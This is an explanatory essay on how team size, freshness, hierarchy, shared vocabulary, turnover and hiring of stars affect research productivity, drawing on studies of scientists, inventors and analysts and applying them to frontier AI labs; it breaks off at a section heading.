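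Larger teams tend to cite more references. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that this explains most of small teams' apparent advantage in disruption. They took papers from a database of about 47 million and randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size.

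They also proposed a replacement that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. On this measure, single authors score 0.19 on average and teams of ten or more score 0.25. The new measure ranks a Nobel-winning paper above an ordinary one 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the original index.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied in the same month with *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Lingfei Wu also co-wrote the original study. Their main example is a 1995 paper reporting a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, made from sodium atoms. Another group had just made one from rubidium, so the sodium paper extended a discovery instead of replacing one. It scores −0.55 on the original index but +0.61 on the new measure.

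This is because the new measure gives an obscure reference as much weight as a famous one. The sodium paper scores −0.59 compared with the rubidium paper, but +0.89 and +0.96 compared with two older papers on trapping atoms. An obscure reference almost guarantees a high score. If 1,000 papers cite a study and only 100 cite one of its references, at least 900 cite the study but not that reference, so the score can't fall below 0.8.

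As a result, the new measure makes nearly all famous work look disruptive. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 score negative on the original index, and 106 of those score positive on the new one. Lin and colleagues could raise the original index's success rate in their own sample from 78% to 89% just by ignoring the minus signs. The new measure's success at picking out Nobel papers is therefore weak evidence that it measures disruption, since it may be measuring fame.

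They also compared papers with equally long reference lists. Among papers with 20, 30 or 40 references, teams were more likely than single authors to write a paper in the most developmental 5%, especially teams of ten or more. This is good evidence for half of the original claim, that large teams develop existing ideas. It doesn't show that small teams disrupt more, because large teams could also write more of the most disruptive papers. Huang and Xie's deletion test also has a weakness, because it changes which references remain as well as how many.

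The disruption index is not currently a good enough reason to break up a large research team. The simplest evidence from the prizes favors large teams. Nobel-winning papers averaged 6.45 authors, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same fields and decades, though a few very large collaborations can raise such an average considerably.

### Fresh teams

The best-known evidence that new people bring original ideas uses the same index. *The critical role of fresh teams in creating original and multi-disciplinary research* (Zeng, Fan and colleagues, 2020) studied 482,566 physics papers from 1893 to 2010. It measured freshness as the share of a team's members who had not published with any of the others before. Fresher teams wrote more disruptive papers, and scientists from a wider range of areas used their work. The results were similar in computer science and chemistry.

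Zeng and colleagues' measure of freshness can differ a lot from Liu and colleagues'. Suppose three people who have published together team up with two others who have also published together. Six of the ten pairs are new, so Liu and colleagues would give the team a freshness of 0.6. Zeng and colleagues would give it zero, because everyone has already published with someone on the team. They found that once they accounted for new members, the share of new pairs had almost no further relation to originality. A lab might therefore get more new ideas from individual recruits than from joining two established groups, though a correlation is weak evidence for that.

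Teams of old collaborators became less disruptive as they grew, whereas fully fresh teams, whose members had never worked together, became more disruptive. Fully fresh teams wrote 54% of the two-author papers but only 4.6% of the eight-author papers. The researchers think large teams may look less original on average because they usually include people who have worked together before, rather than because of their size.

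Teams whose members had shorter careers also wrote more disruptive papers, even among equally fresh teams. Zeng and colleagues suggest that younger researchers are less attached to a field's usual assumptions. This result is hard to reconcile with the finding that high-impact journals have more incumbents, unless impact and originality come from different kinds of team. They may, since fresh teams' papers got no more citations than others once the researchers accounted for members' productivity.

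Zeng and colleagues do not claim that fresh teams cause originality. Someone with an unusual idea may look for new collaborators to work on it. If fresh teams also cite fewer references, the flaw in the index would make them look more original than they are. Another problem, which is harder to fix, is that author lists include only teams that finished a paper. If new teams break up before publishing more often than old ones, those that publish could look impressive even though the average new team does worse than an old one. Those failures matter to a lab because it pays for the staff and chips of every team, including those that never publish.

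### Flat and hierarchical teams

A newcomer with a good idea also needs a say in what the team does. In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) studied how teams divide this influence, using 89,575 papers in which the authors had stated who did what. They counted authors as leads if they conceived, designed, supervised, interpreted or wrote up the research, and as support if they only collected data, ran experiments or gave comments. The lead ratio is the number of leads divided by team size. A team with two leads among eight authors has a ratio of 0.25 and is "tall", while a team in which all eight lead has a ratio of 1 and is "flat".

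The researchers trained a program to estimate the ratio for another 16.4 million papers. Flat teams were more likely to combine topics that rarely appear together, and their papers did less to develop existing ideas. Tall teams' papers got more citations in the first ten years, but flat teams' papers had more after twenty. Leads published more in tall teams, and support staff in flat ones. The general pattern persisted when the same person moved between teams, so it doesn't come only from more original people choosing flat teams.

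The guesses are fairly rough. Their correlation with the true ratios was 0.66, so they capture a little under half of the variation. The measure of development is the disputed index reversed. The novelty result is more reliable because it depends on keywords instead of citations. But a team may also be flat because its problem is new and nobody knows yet who should be in charge.

It is unclear whether research teams are becoming more hierarchical. Xu and colleagues estimated that the share of teams in which fewer than half the members lead rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015. *Not Just Large* (2026) used 150,817 papers with contribution statements and found that teams were becoming flatter in every country it covered, although hierarchical teams dominated in East Asia. The two studies cover different papers and define leadership slightly differently, so both could be right.

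DeepSeek shows how hard it is to apply such a ratio to an AI lab. Its founder calls the company flat, but if the 18 core contributors to its R1 paper were the only leads among the 194 people named, the ratio would be 0.09, compared with an average of 0.38 in *Nature*. However, "core contributor" may not mean the same as "lead". A company can also let people choose their problems while a few of them run the big project, and we can't tell from an author list whether it works that way or has an ordinary hierarchy.

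### What happens when a star scientist dies

A powerful leader can keep new ideas out without meaning to. The best evidence comes from *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019). It has a stronger design than the studies of author lists, in which teams chose their own members, because it relies on deaths, whose timing scientists rarely choose. The paper identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. It used a program that groups papers by topic to find the narrow subfields in which each star had worked, then compared 3,076 of these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive.

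After a star's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, both relative to the comparison subfields. The 8.6% rise doesn't necessarily mean that non-collaborators published more papers than before, because subfields tend to shrink as they age. If their papers fell by 10% in the comparison group but only 2% in the star's subfield, the relative gain would be about 9% (0.98 divided by 0.90). Within five years, the non-collaborators' gain made up for the collaborators' decline.

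Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's old competitors. These newcomers, who weren't necessarily beginners, worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research and cited more work from outside it. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the most-cited 1% rose by 38%, and the number in the next 4% rose by 26%, while the number in the least-cited quarter didn't rise.

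These newcomers brought new ideas to their subfields but did not overturn the existing work. Azoulay and colleagues checked the disruption index and found no sign that the new papers made people stop citing the older ones.

Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a famous scientist. The stars had little formal power to stop them. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award grants from the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Entry by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars, compared with 4% for the less cited ones, and the 4% rise could be due to chance. The stars' former collaborators may also have kept outsiders out, since entry didn't clearly rise where unusually many of them had sat on grant panels.

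"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" warns against applying its results to sciences that depend on a few huge teams, and frontier AI fits that description. An outsider can enter a subfield of biology with one grant, but not the race to train the best model. But the head of an AI lab has more direct control over ideas than most of the star scientists it studied, because somebody has to decide which experiments get the chips. If reputation alone can discourage newcomers, a leader who also controls the compute could discourage them more. Letting researchers use chips without approval, as DeepSeek does, would reduce that danger.

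The study also doesn't show what a new head does for a research group. Outsiders filled the gap a star left in a subfield, but the data count papers by subfield and don't track the star's own laboratory. None of the studies above follows a company's research group before and after it gets a new head. Meta's appointment of Alexandr Wang comes closer, but Meta changed the team, the pay and the supply of chips at the same time. A proper test would compare many laboratories that changed heads with similar ones that didn't.

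### Too many stars

A company can also seek new ideas by hiring people already famous for having them. *Too many cooks spoil the broth* (Groysberg, Polzer and Elfenbein, 2011) tested this in Wall Street research departments, which write reports on companies for investors. Adding stars helped a department at first, but beyond a certain point each further star helped less, and eventually more stars made the department worse.

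strategy+business' *The Diminishing Returns of All-star Teams* describes the data. A star was an analyst who had made *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual All-America team between 1996 and 2001. The measure of success was a survey in which 3,000 clients rated each department on things like the accuracy of its estimates. At the most prestigious firms, ratings started to fall once stars made up more than 44.6% of the analysts. At less prestigious firms, they didn't fall until the share reached 70%. In a department of 50, that is the difference between 22 stars and 35.

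The decline was steeper when the stars covered only a few industries. Groysberg and colleagues think that analysts with similar expertise have trouble combining their work. strategy+business emphasizes egos more, and reports that the researchers believed stars began competing with each other and stopped sharing information. The study accounted for individual performance, so the decline probably wasn't just because the extra stars were worse analysts.

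The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to AI labs. An analyst can write a good report mostly alone, while people who train a model depend on one another's code and data, so friction between stars could do more damage. Frontier labs also have no equivalent of the magazine's list, and many of their ordinary researchers would be stars elsewhere.

The finding about overlapping expertise seems more useful. By this reasoning, a lab that hires ten famous people to work on pre-training may get less from the last few than if it had spread them across data, reinforcement learning and hardware. A high salary buys a person's ability, but the new hire can also end up competing with colleagues over whose plan gets the chips. Meta's nine-figure packages could therefore be worth the money for the first few recruits but not the last, even if all of them are equally good.

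### AI teams and working models

Research teams at AI companies are growing. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) estimates that AI preprints written only by people in industry had an average of 4.6 authors in 2021 and 7.7 in 2025. These figures are approximate because many affiliations were missing from the data. Even in 2025, the average company paper came from a team much smaller than one that builds a frontier model.

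Some evidence also suggests that companies' teams do original work. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) lists, in a table of earlier research, a 2024 study of hundreds of thousands of AI conference papers and 173 notable models. The study found that industry teams' papers were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited, and that these teams produced more record-setting models. But companies can choose to publish only their best results and have more compute than universities, so the difference may have little to do with how their teams work.

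A bigger problem is that a new idea doesn't by itself produce a good model. An idea that worked once in a paper, under conditions its authors chose, still has to work with everything else in a lab's training run. Improvements often overlap, and Gundlach and colleagues found that their combined changes saved much less compute than expected from the separate gains. Finding out which ideas still help in combination takes many experiments and people who know the rest of the system well.

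In the terms of the disruption index, training a frontier model is mostly development. Dozens or hundreds of people refine recently successful methods and make them work at a larger scale. Even critics of large teams would expect such teams to be good at this. An experienced team may have the advantage in this work, because newcomers have to learn the lab's tools and habits before they can tell a bad idea from a mistake in the code.

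The two kinds of work can happen in different teams, or even at different companies. Wu and colleagues found that large teams often built later successes on successful research by small ones. DeepSeek did both kinds of work itself with latent attention, which started with a single researcher. Eight people, most of them at Google, published the Transformer in 2017, but OpenAI built GPT on it and released ChatGPT in 2022.

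## Why does a research group need a shared vocabulary, and how long does one take to form?

Newcomers to a lab have to learn its vocabulary. People who work together shorten their descriptions of whatever they often talk about, until a word or two stands for something that once took a minute to explain. A group's shared vocabulary consists of these short expressions and the assumptions behind them, which outsiders don't understand. The most useful evidence on how these vocabularies form comes from experiments in which students describe pictures to each other.

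### From a sentence to two words

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated eight pairs of Stanford students with a screen between partners. Both partners had the same 12 tangram figures, which are abstract black shapes. One partner, the director, had them in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange them the same way. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time, taking about 25 minutes in total.

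One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", and by the fourth round called it "the ice skater". Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. The largest drop came between the first two rounds.

The matchers played a large part in settling how to describe each figure. In the first round they asked for more detail on 36% of the figures, and only 18% of placements were simple exchanges in which the director named a figure and the matcher accepted the name. By the sixth round, 84% were. In another conversation from the experiment, which Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) reprint, a director first described a figure as someone who seemed to be climbing stairs, then described the position of the feet. Descriptions like this give the listener several ways to see a figure. Once the listener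 accepts one, the speaker can drop the others.

Having fewer figures left to choose from explains at most part of why directors used fewer words. In the first round, descriptions got 4.6 words shorter with each position filled. By the sixth round, they got only 0.4 words shorter per position, although the number of remaining figures fell just as fast. By then the pairs were relying on names they had already agreed on.

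Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite an earlier experiment in which speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could answer. That is a reason to doubt that recruits can learn a lab's vocabulary from its internal documents alone. But learning existing words is a different task from inventing them, and a good glossary would presumably help.

### An asset that a firm can't sell

Economists call a shared vocabulary of this kind a code. Arrow's *Information and Economic Behavior* (1973) uses the term for all the conventional signals and forms that people in an organisation have to learn to communicate. Learning them is an investment that benefits the firm each time people use the code, but the firm has "no way of liquidating it by sale to others". A lab can sell its chips or rent them to a rival, as SpaceX does, but it could not sell its internal nicknames.

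Jacques Crémer, another economist, gave the example of sailors, who say "sheet" instead of "a rope used to flatten the sail." Camerer and Weber quote the passage in *Organizational codes in the lab* (2003) and add that such codes are hard to copy, because nobody can recreate a language without the shared experience behind it.

With two colleagues, Crémer later worked out what the best code would look like. In the model of Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, one person sees a problem and has to describe it to a specialist, but the two can learn only a limited number of words. If a word covers several possible problems, the specialist has to find out which one it is. In the simplest case, the average cost of this is

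$$D=\sum_k p_k\,n_k$$

where *p*ₖ is how often word *k* comes up and *n*ₖ is the number of different problems it covers. The best code has precise words for common problems and vague ones for rare problems.

Suppose a training team sees three kinds of fault, A, B and C, and can learn two words. A makes up 60% of the faults, and B and C make up 20% each. The team should have one word for A and another for "B or C". The specialist then checks an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 possibilities. A second team sees the same faults, but 60% of them are B. Its best code has a word for B and another for "A or C":

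| Vocabulary | First team | Second team | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each team uses its own | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Both use the first team's | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The two codes are equally good, but each works well only for the team that developed it. In this example, 1.6 is also the best average any common code could achieve. The teams should therefore adopt a common code only if they gain more from working together than they lose in precision.

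Crémer and colleagues also found that, in their model, two groups should either share one code or have entirely separate ones, because a partly shared code is worse than at least one of these options. Groups with separate codes can still cooperate through a manager who translates. A common code becomes more attractive when the groups have similar problems, or when sorting out a vague description takes little effort.

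### Scientists who couldn't understand the engineers

Crémer and colleagues describe the Broad Institute, a research organisation in Massachusetts that sequences DNA on a large scale. It had separate groups for molecular biology, production, technology development and software. People communicated well within each group, but scientists and engineers from different groups "could not understand each other's language". In 2002 and 2003 the institute adopted a common vocabulary from the statistical methods factories use to control quality. It then reorganised large projects around teams from several disciplines. Coordination improved and took up less of managers' time.

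Frontier labs are in a similar situation, with specialists in data, chips and reinforcement learning all working on the same model. But the account comes from an interview with the institute's director of sequencing operations, and there was no similar institute that kept its old vocabulary to compare it with. The reorganisation itself may have helped as much as the new vocabulary.

Two groups that use the same word for different things may not notice until something has gone wrong, whereas an unfamiliar word at least makes people ask what it means. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed everyone on board. Crémer and colleagues recount that the Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" and Army pilots did not, so the Army pilots didn't think a rule about aircraft in the no-fly zone applied to them. The two services also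 read an abbreviation for an area of responsibility in opposite ways and interpreted the rules for electronic identification differently.

The stakes in a lab are usually lower, but the same kind of confusion could easily happen. Outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between "training" and "research" in its accounts. A recruit from another company might draw it somewhere else and agree to a budget without realising that it left out the failed runs.

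### Merging two vocabularies

Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, adapted the tangram experiment to see what happens when people with different vocabularies have to work together. Their participants were students at Caltech and Carnegie Mellon. They replaced the tangrams with 16 photographs of offices, many of which showed similar people, furniture and computers.

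Two pairs of students, called "firms", worked separately for 20 rounds. In each round the experimenter showed one partner, the manager, 8 of the 16 pictures in order. The manager described them, and the other partner, the employee, had to pick out the same pictures in the same order. The partners swapped roles every round. Each student earned a dollar a round minus a third of a cent for every second the round took, so a round of 250 seconds paid 17 cents and a round of 50 seconds paid 83.

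The pairs soon developed their own names for the pictures. One pair began by describing a picture at length, as two men and a woman looking at charts on computers, and ended up calling it "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". Another pair named a picture "Uday Rao" because someone in it looked like a professor whose class they were taking.

After the 20 rounds, one firm took over the other. A student from the acquiring firm became the permanent manager and described the pictures to two employees at once, the manager's old partner and a student from the acquired firm. The fourth student dropped out. The merged firm then worked for 10 rounds. Average times across the 11 sessions were as follows:

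| Stage | Average time to complete a round |
| --- | --- |
| First round | 249 seconds |
| Tenth round | 95 |
| Twentieth round | 48 |
| Last five rounds before the merger | 52 |
| First round after the merger | 130 |
| First five rounds after the merger | 111 |
| Last five rounds after the merger | 61 |

All 11 firms were slower in the first five rounds after the merger than before it. The old partners already knew the manager's names for the pictures, but they slowed down too because they had to wait while the manager found other ways to describe the pictures. In the first merged round, they took 114 seconds, compared with 146 for the new employees. By the fourth round, both took about 80 seconds.

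The difficulty of managing two employees instead of one doesn't explain the slowdown. Weber and Camerer ran five control sessions in which groups of three worked together from the start, and these groups were as fast as the pairs.

Even with these controls, the experiment can't separate the effect of new employees knowing a different vocabulary from the effect of their not knowing the manager's. That would require a comparison with employees who had never seen the pictures. Weber and Camerer suggest that such beginners might even learn faster, since they would have no old names to get in the way. For a lab, the equivalent comparison is between hiring a rival's researcher and hiring a new graduate, but the experiment doesn't account for the rival's researcher knowing far more about training models.

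The merger also saved labour, because three people now did the work of four. Allowing for this, Weber and Camerer calculated that the merged firm would match the old ones if it averaged 69 seconds. It was much slower than that for five rounds and faster from the sixth. Someone who judged the merger after five rounds would have called it a failure and missed the modest success that followed.

### Too much optimism, then blame

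Before the merger, the students predicted how long the merged firm would take on average. They had a list of both firms' earlier times, and the student who dropped out would win up to $10 for an accurate guess. The average time before the merger was 52 seconds. The students' average prediction was 69 seconds, but the average result was 86, so the slowdown was twice what they expected. Of the 43 predictions, 33 were too optimistic.

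The students had all struggled to invent names about half an hour earlier, yet they still underestimated how hard it would be to do it again with a stranger. Executives who have never had to learn the other firm's vocabulary may be even more optimistic. Weber and Camerer suspected this and proposed an experiment with people who join only after the names are short and working well.

When the merged firms slowed down, people tended to think less of whoever came from the other firm. On a scale of 1 to 9, acquired employees rated their old partner's competence 6.7 and their new manager's 4.8. Employees from the acquiring firm rated the manager they knew 7.3 and the new employee 6.2, even though they recognised that the new employee had the harder job. Managers also rated the new employee lower, but that difference could be due to chance.

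Some of the conversations turned hostile. One manager kept telling a new employee to look for the coffee mugs, which appeared in several pictures. Her old firm had called the correct picture "cupboard in back", so she asked whether it had a cupboard. The manager answered, "I don't know, just look for the coffee mugs!" The picture did have a cupboard, and a yes would have told her which one to choose.

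If a manager at a company mistakes a recruit's unfamiliar vocabulary for incompetence and replaces the recruit, the replacement has to start from the beginning. The students in the experiment couldn't fire anybody or resign, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

### How long a lab might need

The 20 rounds before the merger took at most 40 minutes, estimated by drawing straight lines between the average times for the first, tenth and twentieth rounds. That total is a poor guide to how long a research group would need, because a lab has far more than 16 things to name. The number of repetitions is probably a better guide. Each tangram figure came up six times, and each office picture about ten times before the merger.

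By that measure, a lab would develop vocabulary faster for some parts of its work than for others. A team that sees a bug every day might have a name for it within two weeks. Something that happens only at the end of a large training run might come up once every few months, so a group would need well over a year to see it six times. This could be one reason why people who have been through several large runs together are hard to replace, though I am extrapolating from research with students and pictures.

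A shared vocabulary is also harder to build in research than in the experiments. The pictures never changed, and the experimenter knew which ones were right. Researchers often have to name things that nobody yet understands, and a name can imply an explanation. If a team calls a sudden jump in a model's error "the data problem", its members may stop looking for a fault in the code. The students also shared an interest in finishing quickly, while researchers may be competing for chips or credit.

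Warglien's *Language and economic organization* describes another experiment, in which pairs had to invent a language of arbitrary signs for geometric figures. When the same figures kept coming back, the pairs made up a separate label for each. But when the figures kept changing, they developed something like a grammar, with signs for individual features that they could combine to describe a figure they had never seen. A research group needs both kinds of language, because it can give nicknames to the tools it uses every day but has to describe a new result in terms that other people can work out.

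The experiment with office pictures may understate the problem, because even a group of two or three people with 16 pictures, about the simplest organisation possible, took more than twice as long after the merger. Real companies, though, have months to recover, and Crémer and colleagues cite a later experiment in which merged groups eventually did as well as unmerged ones. The damage may be temporary, but a lead in AI can last only a few weeks, so a lab could still lose first place while it recovers.

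Managers can perhaps shorten the time a shared vocabulary takes to form. Some students in Weber and Camerer's experiment asked for a few minutes to talk before the merged rounds began. A McKinsey consultant told Weber and Camerer that he advised merged companies to give people from both sides a new task, so that neither side could rely on its old habits. The experiment had not tested either remedy. A lab's structure also matters. Kocak and Warglien, in *When Three's a Crowd*, start from the premise that groups working separately each develop their own code. If that is right, Meta's decision to set TBD Lab apart would have helped its 50 or so members talk to each other but made it harder for them to talk to the rest of the company.

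### Knowing whom to ask

A team can also work fast because its members know who knows what, which psychologists call transactive memory. When the network connecting the chips has a problem, an experienced team goes straight to the person who understands networks, and nobody else has to remember the details. The team can therefore use more knowledge than any one member could hold.

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble a radio, some in groups of three and others alone. A week later everyone had to remember the procedure and build a radio in a group of three. Those who had learned together stayed in their groups, while those who had learned alone worked with strangers. The groups that had trained together remembered more and built better radios.

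People who train together may also like each other more or try harder. Liang and colleagues therefore analysed videotapes of the groups at work for three signs of transactive memory: members remembering different parts of the job, working together smoothly and trusting each other's knowledge. They concluded that transactive memory explained most of the benefit of training together. But only the groups that had trained together already knew each other, so the experiment can't rule out every other effect of knowing one's colleagues.

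Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that studies in laboratories and workplaces have consistently found that groups with more developed transactive memory perform better. In workplaces, good performance could be the cause rather than the effect, since successful teams are more likely to stay together long enough to learn who is good at what.

Transactive memory may be more useful in research than a set of nicknames because it can carry over to new problems. *Transactive Memory Systems, Learning, and Learning Transfer* (2005) reports that groups that already had a transactive memory system and had done two related tasks were more likely to grasp the general principles behind those tasks. For example, knowing which colleague understands networks is still useful after the network changes, as long as that colleague stays in the group.

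A newcomer lacks this knowledge even if everyone speaks plainly. A directory can list people's specialities, but it won't show whose estimates are usually too optimistic. Colleagues also don't know what the newcomer is good at, so they may not ask for help with it. When an experienced person leaves, the group loses that person's knowledge and the habit of relying on it.

### When everyone agrees

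All of this favours teams that stay together, but people who have worked together for years may also come to believe the same things. Camerer and Weber tested a mild version of this danger with pictures, and found that groups with strong, consistent codes did worse in new situations. Their paper is an unfinished draft, so the result is tentative. Arrow had already warned that a firm may keep a code that no longer suits its circumstances, because it is easier to go on using it than to learn a new one.

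The best-known argument for limiting agreement comes from a computer model in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991). The model has an organisation of 50 people and a world with 30 facts to discover, each either +1 or −1. People start with random beliefs, so on average they are right about 10 facts, wrong about 10 and have no opinion on the other 10. The organisation also has a code, which in this model means its official beliefs, not its vocabulary, and which starts out empty.

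In each period, two kinds of learning take place:

- People learn from the code. Wherever it holds an opinion that differs from theirs, they adopt it with probability *p*₁.
- The code learns from the people who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with it about a fact, it changes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₂)ᵏ, where *k* is the number of them who disagree minus the number who don't.

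If three of these better-informed people disagree with the code, one agrees, and *p*₂ is 0.5, then *k* is 2 and the chance that the code changes is 1 − 0.5², or 75%. Nobody in the model learns from the world directly or from other people. Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs as the code, including any false ones, and learning stops.

March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting. The organisation knew the most when the code learned quickly from people and people learned slowly from the code. Suppose somebody is right about a fact and the code is wrong. If *p*₁ is 0.9, that person has a 10% chance of still holding the correct belief after one period and a 0.1% chance after three. If *p*₁ is 0.1, the chances are 90% and 73%. A slow learner is much more likely to stay right long enough for the code to change.

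A group that mixes fast and slow learners does better than one in which everybody learns at the same average speed. But before the organisation settles down, the fast learners gain most of the knowledge while the slow ones supply most of the new information, so nobody has a personal reason to be slow. In a lab, someone who keeps defending an unpopular idea might be useful to everyone else and still get a poor performance review.

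### Moderate turnover

Newcomers can improve the code, as slow learners do. March gave each person a fixed chance of leaving in each period and being replaced by someone with random beliefs. These recruits knew less, on average, than the people they replaced. But most of what the veterans knew was already in the code, while a recruit occasionally brought a correct belief that the code lacked. Moderate turnover therefore improved the code when people learned quickly from it. When they learned slowly, turnover made the code worse, because people left before the organisation had used what they knew.

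Turnover mattered most when the world changed. March gave each of the 30 facts a 2% chance of flipping per period. Without turnover, the code became moderately accurate, then got worse until it was no better than chance, because once everyone agreed with it, nobody was left to correct it. With 10% turnover, or about five new people per period, it stayed moderately accurate.

Changes in AI research can make a group's shared opinion wrong. When post-training became much more productive in 2024, a group that was sure progress would come mainly from larger pre-training runs would soon have been wrong. A few recruits who had seen the new methods work elsewhere could have corrected the group, if they hadn't adopted its opinion first.

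The 10% can't be turned into a hiring target, because a period in the model has no particular length. The model also leaves out the main reason turnover hurt groups in the experiments with pictures and radios, which is that people had to learn to work with each other again. And a lab can check its beliefs by running experiments, so its members don't have to rely on one another's opinions as the people in March's model do. But when compute is scarce, people tend to test the ideas they already find plausible, so some mistaken beliefs can go untested.

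March's advice also depends on whom a lab hires. Recruits improve the code only because their beliefs differ from it, so the benefit shrinks if the organisation hires people who already agree with the code. The studies of fresh teams and originality fit this part of the model, though they don't show cause and effect.

### Reliable teams and first place

A team that communicates well usually produces more reliable results. March pointed out that reliability can be a disadvantage in a race with many competitors, because finishing first depends on an unusually good result.

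Suppose the results of five labs follow the same bell curve, so each has a 20% chance of producing the best model. If one lab doubles the spread of its results without changing its average, its chance of producing the best model rises to about 31%, but it also becomes more likely to finish last. Its chance of producing the best model would still be about 24% if its average also fell by half of a rival's standard deviation. With only one rival, the lab with the higher average is more likely to win, whatever the spread.

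A lab that is behind may have good reason to replace an established team with people who have never worked together, even if it expects them to do worse on average, because their results may vary more. A leading lab has less reason to take that risk. But this reasoning considers only one model release, and a frontier lab releases several models a year. If the new team spends its first year learning to communicate, its early results may be worse than the old team's and no more varied, and the lab would have given up reliability without improving its chance of catching up.

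## What happens when research groups are merged, hired away or leave together?

If a new team can take a year to learn to communicate, a lab in a hurry may prefer to acquire one that already works well. It can buy the company that employs the team, hire several colleagues at once, or merge two groups of its own. The result depends on where the team's advantage comes from. Researchers should keep their own skill when they move, but they keep their skill at working with particular colleagues only if those colleagues move too. If the advantage comes from the organisation's chips, code, data and procedures, they lose it when they leave.

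### Inventors who lost a collaborator

Team-specific capital is the part of people's productivity that exists only while they work with particular colleagues. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, measured it with patent and tax records for American inventors from 1996 to 2012. They found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger and matched each to a living inventor who was born in the same year and had applied for as many patents. They then compared 14,150 people who had patented with the dead inventors and 13,350 who had patented with the living ones:

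$$\text{effect}=(Y_{\text{after}}-Y_{\text{before}})_{\text{lost a collaborator}}-(Y_{\text{after}}-Y_{\text{before}})_{\text{did not}}$$

*Y* is earnings or patents. Subtracting the comparison group's change removes anything that affected everyone, such as ageing or a recession. The method assumes that, without the deaths, both groups' earnings and patents would have changed by the same amount. This is plausible because they moved in parallel before the deaths.

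Eight years after a collaborator's death, the survivors earned about $7,000 a year less than they otherwise would have, or 4%. Their output of patents, weighted by citations, was 15% lower. The gap opened gradually, probably because patents take time and the survivors still benefited from earlier joint work. A lab that loses a good team could likewise release a strong model soon afterwards if the team had done most of the work before it left.

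Inventors who had worked at the same firm as the person who died, but had never patented with them, lost nothing. They filed slightly more patents, perhaps because the death left them more resources or a better chance of promotion. The surviving collaborators' loss was about as large when one collaborator had worked at a university and the other at a company, so it doesn't come mainly from disruption at a shared employer.

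Over the whole period after an inventor's death, surviving co-inventors filed about 9% fewer patents. The drop was only about 3% when all their joint patents with that inventor were excluded, so most of the loss was work they could no longer do together.

Two results suggest that people become productive partners mainly through experience working together, not because some pairs naturally suit each other. Survivors who worked near many similar inventors found new collaborators sooner but still lost as much, so trouble finding another good match probably doesn't explain most of the loss. The loss also roughly doubled if the pair had first patented together four years earlier. Jaravel and colleagues don't treat this part of their evidence as causal.

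Half of the survivors had shared only one patent with the person who died, so a close research team may lose more than these averages suggest. But a large lab may find it easier to cover for a missing person. And someone who resigns, unlike someone who dies, can take what they know to a rival lab.

### Star analysts who changed banks

Wall Street provides better evidence on what people can take with them to a new employer. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Stars were again those whom clients had voted into *Institutional Investor*'s annual ranking. Of the stars who changed banks, 46% did poorly in the following year. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later.

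Analysts who change banks can lose help they relied on, even though they usually keep the same industry and clients and most don't have to leave New York. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch spent three days trying to get information that an assistant there would have found in less than an hour. Yet 85% of the people interviewed on Wall Street believed that an analyst's performance didn't depend on the bank.

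The size of the drop depended on where the analysts went and whether anyone came with them, according to *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), a more technical study of the same question:

| Kind of move | Change in the star's performance |
| --- | --- |
| To a bank with weaker capabilities, or alone | The largest declines |
| To a bank with similar capabilities | A decline for two years |
| To a bank with stronger capabilities | No significant decline |
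| With other team members | No significant decline |

Both the organisation and the team seem to matter, but the evidence for teams is weaker than it looks. Analysts who can persuade colleagues to follow them may be better than those who move alone, or may have waited for a better offer. The clients' votes are also an imperfect measure, because a small bank's reports may reach fewer voters, which would lower an analyst's ranking even if the analysis was as good as before.

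Even a group that moves together can break up soon afterwards. When the bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity operation took 70 people to County NatWest, but most of the stars among them left within two years. Hiring sprees didn't go well either. Prudential Securities set out in 1987 to become one of the top American investment banks and hired 30 senior bankers and 12 star analysts in five months. By 1988 it had stopped hiring analysts and fired a quarter of the stars.

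Many stars also quit the bank that had hired them, about 36% within three years and another 29% in the next two, so only about a third stayed for five years. A lab that pays a researcher hundreds of millions of dollars may likewise have little time to earn the money back.

Groysberg and colleagues also cite a study of 2,086 mutual fund managers, which attributed 30% of a fund's performance to the manager and 70% to the institution. Nobody has calculated such a split for AI labs. AI researchers depend on one another and on expensive equipment much more than fund managers do, so the individual's share could be lower. But a single good idea can improve every model a lab trains afterwards, which could make the share higher.

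### Teams inside an acquired company

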